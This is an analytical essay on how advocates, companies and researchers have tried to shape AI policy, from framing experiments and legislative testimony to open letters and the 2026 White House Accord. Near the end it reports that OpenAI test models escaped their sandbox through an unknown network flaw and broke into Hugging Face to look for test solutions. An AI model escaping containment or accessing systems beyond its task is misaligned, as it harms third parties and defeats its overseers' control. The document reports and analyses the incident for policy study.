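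The experiments tested 32 short texts, which participants had to keep on screen for at least 30 seconds. Control groups read nothing. Some texts explained that people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results. Others called the system "rigged" in favor of corporations, or asked readers to imagine a better future. Participants then answered questions about how AI works, which policies they supported, how much a candidate's position on AI mattered to them, and whether they believed society could reduce bias in AI.

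The last two topics come closest to action, but the charts the FrameWorks Institute published to support its recommendations show only changes in understanding. Two texts about human involvement reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. A text that described AI as an "echo" of the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%. If each of the 32 texts was tested on, say, five outcomes, about eight results would have passed the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone.

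The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit released that August, turns the findings into guidance for advocates and organizers. It recommends showing how people shape AI, so that the public sees it as something they can influence, and giving concrete examples of harm from real life. The advice is reasonable, and it resembles what Seismic's researchers concluded by a different method. But it relies on evidence that the texts helped people understand AI, most of it gathered before those people had used a chatbot. Organizers still have to guess whether anyone who understands AI better will turn up to a meeting.

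## What lawmakers hear and respond to

An advocate can try to influence policy without first persuading voters, by emailing legislators, testifying at a hearing or sending an agency her views on a proposed rule. These contacts leave better records than most persuasion does, but the records show much more about what officials heard than about what changed their minds.

### Emails to state legislators

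Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories about AI get legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does. In late 2021, working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails emphasized either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

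The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to read more, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff put the effect of stories at 30%. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition.

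These increases are relative to the control group, so their practical size depends on how many control offices responded. If 5% did, a 34% increase would make it 6.7%, or about 40 more offices among the 2,400 or so that received a story. At that response rate, the difference between stories and expert information would be 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The experiment is good evidence that neither approach is far better at getting a click, but it can't show that they work equally well.

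The experiment measured attention through clicks, and nobody recorded whether a legislator changed her opinion, sponsored a bill or voted differently. It therefore did not test the blog article's claim that stories are "just as persuasive" as expert information. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator, and an opponent of AI regulation may have wanted to see what the other side was saying. Part of the effect may be that an article or fact sheet about AI is more tempting to open than a think tank's home page.

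Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed an AI law. The second result suggests that outsiders get the most attention before a state has settled its approach, although states without an AI law may differ from the others in many other ways. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. State legislators considered over a thousand AI bills in 2025 and have probably received many more emails on the subject since the experiment, so one from a think tank may no longer stand out.

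In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes an experiment that used a stronger measure but was not about AI. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random from a set of 16. He could then compare their positions on the bills he had briefed them on with their positions on the rest. The center introduced his work as "an optimistic account of lawmakers." Researchers could run a similar experiment by briefing legislators on some of the AI bills before them and tracking their votes.

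### Whether Congress follows the public

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether members of Congress take up AI as an issue after the public does. Schiff collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He searched them for keywords that indicated an economic frame (innovation), a geopolitical frame (competition with China) or an ethical frame. A tweet could contain several frames or none.

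The last two columns of the table show how Congress's tweets changed in weeks when the public's tweets with the same frame rose by one standard deviation.

| Frame | Share of public's AI tweets | Share of Congress's AI tweets | Change in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 100% | 100% | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | +13.1% | 0.149 |
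| Competition | 4% | 13% | +3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special influence on ethics.

The figures in the table can't establish who leads, because they compare tweets from the same week. When Schiff reversed the comparison, a rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public, but the relationship was just as statistically significant (p = 0.002). The percentages would differ even if neither side led, because a handful of tweets a week from Congress varies proportionally far more than tens of thousands from the public. The difference is therefore not evidence that influence runs from the public to Congress.

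Schiff's second analysis is better evidence. It used earlier weeks to predict later ones. The public's tweets accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, but Congress's tweets did not similarly predict the public's attention. Even so, a product launch or a scandal could have reached AI enthusiasts on Twitter first and Congress a week later, without either group influencing the other.

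The contrast between innovation and ethics is also weaker than it looks. In the same-week comparison, the estimated effects were 0.46 additional tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The data are too limited to show that Congress ignored the public on ethics.

People who tweeted with #AI were not typical voters either, and Schiff thinks this probably explains their enthusiasm for innovation. Over the three years, the ethical frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than these users must have driven most of the growth in Congress. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), concludes that the agenda remained primarily expert-driven, which fits what Haas wrote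 about expert networks. According to *Looking through a policy window*, advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at winning attention, but federal policy largely added their concerns to a traditional strategy for innovation.

Later research on subjects other than AI suggests that the public has more influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If the same holds for AI, a small group of active voters could matter more to a legislator than the large majorities in opinion polls.

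### Press coverage before ChatGPT

Lawmakers also read the news. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI: competition between great powers, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and by 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three together. The killer robots frame was almost as common as competition in 2015 but was the rarest of the four by 2020. The gold rush frame peaked in 2018.

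CSET worried that press coverage focused on competition could undermine cooperation on safety testing and global standards. However, more than 95% of the articles it studied used none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting. Schiff, using keywords, found the competition frame in 69% of the *New York Times* articles on AI that he collected. The two studies used different articles, but most of the gap in their results probably comes from how they defined the frames. A long article can mention China once without presenting AI as a race. Claims that one frame "dominates" the debate depend heavily on how the researcher counts.

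Articles that used CSET's frames mentioned political leaders and the heads of technology companies more often than academics, authors and computer scientists. The race account was thus already prominent years before Trump's executive order.

### Whom state legislators listen to

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked state legislators whom they should listen to on AI. The paper came out in January 2026, but the survey took place in late 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 of the 7,355 invited legislators took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

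Each legislator ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. They also ranked the public higher, while Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and academics. But when asked specifically about AI's ethical and social effects, members of both parties ranked academics second on average.

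The paper also follows four state laws through hearings and votes. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican representative proposed a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters argued instead for transparency, saying nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show the software was free of bias and kept one for public access to information about it. The amended bill passed unanimously.

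The account of AI risk that prevailed in Idaho had commercial backing. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft and amend the bill. His industry loses business when courts release people without bail, which the software makes easier. The state's association of criminal defense attorneys opposed the bill because they thought the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. A warning about AI's present harms may be correct even when it comes from an industry that AI threatens.

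Two Colorado laws suggest, but don't prove, that it matters who testifies. In 2021, ten insurance associations and other business witnesses opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or sought radical changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have reassured Republicans, but the second bill dealt with police and schools rather than private insurers, and the company that fought it, Clearview AI, had little lobbying experience. Both bills became law, so they also provide little evidence about why other bills failed.

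Jacobson and colleagues think the chance of agreement between the parties has been shrinking since 2022, as lobbying has become better organized and bills stricter. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws shows that the parties can still agree on who may regulate, even where they disagree about what the rules should be.

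### Witnesses in the Senate

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony and argues that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and shaped how senators understood AI.

Her list of witnesses supports a weaker claim. Of the 21 people on it, she classes eight only as technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more had ties to both industry and research, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two had formerly worked in industry. The total is 13 if all of them count as industry witnesses. But a former OpenAI employee at a hearing on "insiders' perspectives" was hardly there to speak for OpenAI, and three of the eight ran smaller companies and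 testified about election deepfakes. More strikingly, the list includes three representatives of news and broadcasting but nobody from a labor union or a civil rights organization.

According to Leach, industry witnesses promoted three beliefs that senators adopted. One was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses," without the caveat. The other two were that AI is inevitable and that American companies developing it advance the nation's values against China's.

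In her account, these beliefs made some remedies seem reasonable and others absurd. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation," or rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Altman urged senators not to hold back small companies and open-source developers. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned against copying Chinese rules. A pause on development fared worst, with Blumenthal comparing the industry to a gold rush and saying of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

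The order in which people spoke doesn't always fit the idea that senators picked up these beliefs from industry. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie "is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Also at the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces the Chinese Communist Party's values, long before Gupta testified at the fifth. Both senators may well have heard such ideas from companies elsewhere, but they could also have found them in the press, where competition with China was already a common frame.

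Leach chose passages to illustrate each theme but doesn't say how often each appeared, so readers can't tell how typical they are. She also doesn't compare these hearings with others that had different witnesses, as Steven Lukes, whose work she builds on, might suggest with his comparison of the two steel cities. Blumenthal's remark about a pause may also have been a prediction about politics rather than a view he had absorbed. He still supported regulation, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley released a bipartisan framework for AI legislation.

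Public hearings are only part of what senators hear. In September 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a private forum on AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023), Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren wanted such forums open to the public, and Warren complained that technology giants could talk to senators and "answer no tough questions." A researcher who reads only the public transcripts may underestimate industry's influence.

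### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. They also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test the common suspicion that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information they can't match. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI. After removing short comments, duplicates and other files, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

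An average-length comment from a business cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources other groups cited relative to businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.3 |
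| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 (not significant) |

Businesses cited mostly websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited far more law. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave legal arguments to their associations. If so, a company's own comment shows only part of the evidence its side submits.

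Groups of every kind cited their own work. Just 38 organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. In the paper's count of research citations, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which had not gone through peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. Preprints are common in AI research and made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited.

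Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. This usefully corrects the image of companies burying agencies in studies. But a citation count is a limited test, because a company can also overwhelm an agency with technical claims that cite nothing, or rely on test results that no outsider has seen. Businesses also submitted more of the comments in the sample than any other group.

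The label "honest broker" has a similar problem. The political scientist Roger Pielke used it for experts who widen the range of options before a policymaker, as opposed to advocates, who narrow it. Tran and colleagues apply the label to civil society groups because the groups cited many kinds of sources. But a group could cite laws, articles and reports that all favor the same policy. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and they acknowledge that citations only indicate a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence.

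Removing mass campaigns and short comments also removed many personal stories. One of the letters that Tran and colleagues flagged as near-duplicates came from an animation artist who said AI companies had used artists' work without consent or payment and were now competing with them. The researchers had good reason to drop such letters, since earlier research found that mass comments have little measurable effect on final rules. But if regulators respond to stories as legislators did in the email experiment, counting citations misses some of what influences them.

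None of this shows which comments changed a rule. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to regulation. Tran and colleagues recount research in other fields by Susan Yackee and others, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency found that they valued data and technical recommendations. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited comments, they left the binding text unchanged. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they read it.

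### How companies can capture policy

Regulatory capture shifts regulation away from the public's interests and towards those of the regulated industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on interviews to describe how this might happen in AI, through channels that include agenda-setting, advocacy, academic ties and control of information.

Agenda-setting determines which questions officials try to answer. A committee that asks how to protect America's lead over China may never ask whether employers should have to explain why software rejected a job applicant. Advocacy means pressing for a particular answer, as Montgomery did when she asked for precision regulation. Lobbying and campaign donations can make officials more willing to listen.

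Companies' ties to academia matter because legislators of both parties say they listen to academics. Companies fund university research, sponsor academic events and control much of the data and computing power that AI research requires. They can therefore influence which questions researchers study without altering the results.

Control of information is the hardest channel of influence to observe. A developer knows what its tests found and how often its systems have failed, and it can choose what to publish where no law requires disclosure. A regulator who sees only the favorable results could reach a wrong conclusion even if she reasons well from them.

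Interviews can identify channels of influence that public records miss, but they can't show how often companies use those channels or succeed when they do. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a final rule doesn't prove regulatory capture just because it resembles what a company wanted. The company may have been right, or the agency may have agreed with it from the start.

Companies accused of being too close to regulators can also reply, with good reason, that officials need to know how frontier models work, which safeguards are practical and what a test would cost, and that developers often know this best. A regulator who refused to talk to them could write a rule that nobody can follow or that misses the real danger. It is better to make regulators less dependent on any one company, for example by hiring government experts, requiring developers to report incidents and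 letting independent researchers test models. In the survey of state legislators, support for building government expertise on AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

### Safety language against regulation

A company can also oppose binding rules while agreeing that AI is dangerous. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how people use "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

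Suppose a company designs a test for whether its models could help someone make a weapon, publishes a reassuring result and proposes the test as the industry standard. Legislators may decide that the problem is under control, even though the company chose the question, the passing score and the examiner.

The test might still be the best one available. A legislature could adopt it, set its own passing score and have an independent body run it. Safety language has also supported binding law, such as California's SB 53. Whether such language weakens oversight depends on what a company says about the next step, particularly whether it accepts mandatory outside checks.

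### Evidence first, or rules first

Almost everyone in this debate says that policy should follow evidence. In a 2021 memorandum, President Biden told agencies to make "evidence-based decisions." President Trump withdrew the memorandum in 2025 but ordered agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. The two still disagreed sharply about regulation, so accepting the principle does little to settle what policy should be.

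AI companies have called for evidence-based policymaking too. Critics, including Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), suspect this is a way to delay regulation. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to put off rules for years. Tran and colleagues repeat this criticism and see a conflict between industry's demand for evidence and how few sources businesses cite in their own comments.

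That conflict suggests that some companies hold opponents to a higher standard than they meet themselves, but it is weak evidence of a plan to delay. The businesses that commented may not be the ones that called for evidence-based policy, and a company can sincerely want more research before accepting a costly rule.

The critics' better argument is that if a legislature waits for proof that a model is dangerous, and only the developer can run the relevant tests, the developer has some control over when regulation begins. Waiting is also a poor way to learn about a disaster that could happen only once.

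But acting early can produce a bad rule. The European Union's computation threshold could be an example because it may leave out companion chatbots. Evidence can also change which danger deserves attention first.

Some rules avoid much of this dilemma because they are meant to produce evidence. Legislators can require developers to report serious incidents, publish test results or protect whistleblowers without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. These rules still impose costs, and companies may reasonably object to revealing trade secrets. But a company that asks for more evidence before regulation has less reason to oppose a requirement to share the evidence it already has.

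## From open letters to voluntary commitments

People who want to change AI policy often address officials and the public at once by publishing an open letter. An organizer drafts a short text, collects signatures from well-known people and gives it to the press. In both 2023 and 2026, AI companies made new safety promises at the White House within months of such letters, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letters led to the promises.

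Four tests help to check whether an open letter influenced policy. The letter must have come before officials made their decision, and it must have reached someone with the power to act. The third test is whether officials adopted the letter's distinctive demands, which makes it more likely that they drew on it than if they merely acted on the same subject. The last is whether something else could explain the outcome. If officials and signatories were both reacting to the same news, a letter could pass the other three tests without having made any difference.

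### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its pause letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 30,000 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

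Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this." In October he quoted it in a speech but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet. A week later he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, the United States announced its own, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

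The signatories had access to politicians, but some had it before they signed anything. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, six days before the statement appeared. He may have cared more that independent scientists also signed the statement and that it gave him a sentence he could quote.

Sunak's government announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March, about a week before the pause letter, largely to build up Britain's own capabilities. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently called for slowing the race to "God-like AI," to lead the taskforce. The letters can't explain why the government created the taskforce, but they may help explain why it turned to safety and later became the institute.

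Officials took up little of what the signatories asked for. No government imposed a pause, and the Bletchley declaration did not mention extinction. The pause letter had also made a lesser request, for public funding of technical safety research. The AI safety institutes came closer to meeting that one, but they had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

ChatGPT would have brought AI to ministers' attention anyway. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts that the White House had called in the heads of AI companies on May 4, and that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies that July and September. ChatGPT had already drawn attention to AI, and the letters most likely steered that attention towards extreme risks. Some of their influence later faded. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped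 "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Why company leaders signed

The heads of AI companies signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI and kept building it. Some critics suspected that they wanted publicity, because warning that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful. Others suspected that they wanted favorable rules, because a large company can afford licensing requirements that a small one cannot. Timnit Gebru, who studies AI's social harms, objected to hearing about runaway AI from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies."

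These motives do not make a company's warning false, and they explain little about the professors, most of whom had no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited of them, had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger.

A company's response to a binding rule is better evidence of its motives than its leader's signature on a public statement. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed the same one-sentence statement a year earlier, so their signatures were little guide to how their companies would lobby.

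### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published a more drastic demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. So did former officials from opposite ends of American politics, including Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's chief strategist Steve Bannon.

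Access to former officials did not bring a ban any closer. The next big American decision on AI, Trump's December order against state AI laws, went in the opposite direction. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence eleven months after the statement. By then AI agents had broken into a company's systems and the head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, so Sanders had newer reasons to act. His ban would also be permanent, whereas the signatories would lift theirs once their conditions were met.

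The White House adopted the statement's key word with a different meaning. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the White House wanted a term that captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Trump may not have taken the word from FLI, since AI companies already used it to advertise their ambitions. But advocates who ask Congress to ban superintelligence must now explain that they don't mean every program the government calls by that name. The public may not adopt the new term. In a poll the firm cites, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence."

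The usual objection to a ban is that rivals would not comply with it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to a roadmap towards superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that America would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

Roussel and colleagues reply with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If either state loses control, both get a payoff of −C.

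In a simplified case, the states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything, and a state that races against a paused rival always finishes first. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad losing control would be relative to how good victory would be. Breaking the pause is the better choice only if C is below about 2.3. A government that puts C at 3 should therefore keep to a pause as long as its rival does.

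Roussel and colleagues find a range of conditions in which two rival states both prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but each fears being the only one to stop. Either might still race if it expected the other to cheat, so they would need some way to check that neither was training models in secret.

In the model, the purpose of warnings is to raise C in the minds of officials. Roussel and colleagues argue that this is happening, citing the open letters, government actions and polls. The letters are weak evidence because most of the signatories don't decide national policy. Two of the paper's seven authors work at FLI, which published two of the letters, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

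The polling is more independent. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated FLI's finding. But support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternatives offered, as it did when the AI Policy Institute's poll let voters choose guardrails instead.

### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter

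In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on their ability to exploit software flaws when the models escaped, using a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models did this because they had concluded that the test's solutions might be there, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

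A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace.

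They asked for governance tools and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this distinction because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or when to act. The signatories did disagree. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried that the tools could become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Headlines left out much of this. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quoted the request for tools accurately, but the headline presented it as a demand to slow down.

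*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But in an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Nearly half of all the signatories worked at Anthropic.

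The breach and the letter came so close together that their effects are hard to tell apart, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the breach have prompted it? | Could the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Trump's order on early access to new models | No | No |
| June 4 | Draft bill with safety rules for the largest models | No | No |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Unlikely |
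| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Its timing or details | Unlikely |
| September 12 | Amodei's call to slow down | Yes | Yes |
| September 29 | White House Accord | Yes | Yes |

Trump's June order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House was thus already worried enough about frontier models to want early access, and already preferred to keep that access voluntary.

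The FRONTIER Act also began before the breach. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces it to a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4. The breach may still have made their colleagues more willing to listen.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest link to the breach. It would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Representative Ted Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and said that the danger of advanced AI was "no longer theoretical." But Lieu had also signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, so the breach probably gave him an occasion to act on an existing concern. He may have had some of the text ready, since two days is little time to draft a bill.

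The breach probably made some employees readier to sign the letter and journalists readier to report it, but it doesn't fully explain the letter. The text never mentions the breach, and Anthropic had published research in June that pointed to the need for pacing tools. If the breach had prompted the letter, organizers would have had only a week to collect more than a thousand signatures across rival companies. On the day the letter came out, Altman said that society might need time to "harden around these new capability levels," according to Gold.

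### Whether the warnings were a coordinated campaign

Three months later, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, offered a different explanation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang alleges that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, made a premeditated effort to build support for a government-imposed slowdown by exploiting the breach, the letter and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher.

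No one disputes that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Wang links them to effective altruism through past jobs, donors and political donations. For example, one of Guidelight's leaders used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund set up by the disgraced cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried.

These ties suggest that the organizers shared a worldview, as one would expect of people who organize a letter together. They don't show that signatories at competing companies followed instructions, and nobody has suggested that the organizers caused the breach. Wang also writes that the employees called on the government to slow AI development, but they asked only for the means to slow it. His evidence does show that the letter was less spontaneous than its thousand signatures might suggest.

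### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed in July. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems outside their assigned task. Because that breach was one of his reasons, the essay can't be treated as a wholly separate cause.

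The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

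Anthropic promised to take the first of these steps, the only one it could take alone. Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession, because a model used only internally can still help build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

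Critics again suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leading companies agree to slow down, they may keep their lead. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development.

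Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had long drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His offer to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic counts somewhat in his favor, since he made it before any rival had agreed to do the same. But Karpf mainly asked who should set the pace, and that question remains even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

Amodei reached the highest officials but failed to persuade them. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." In China, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to restrict chip sales to China.

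### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

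The one-page accord has four main commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

The accord's wording suggests that it responds more to the breach than to the warnings. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which is almost exactly what happened at Hugging Face. None of the four commitments limits the pace of development or deals with automated AI research, the main concerns of the employees' letter and Amodei's essay. The commitments also omit the international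 effort that the employees had asked the government to support.

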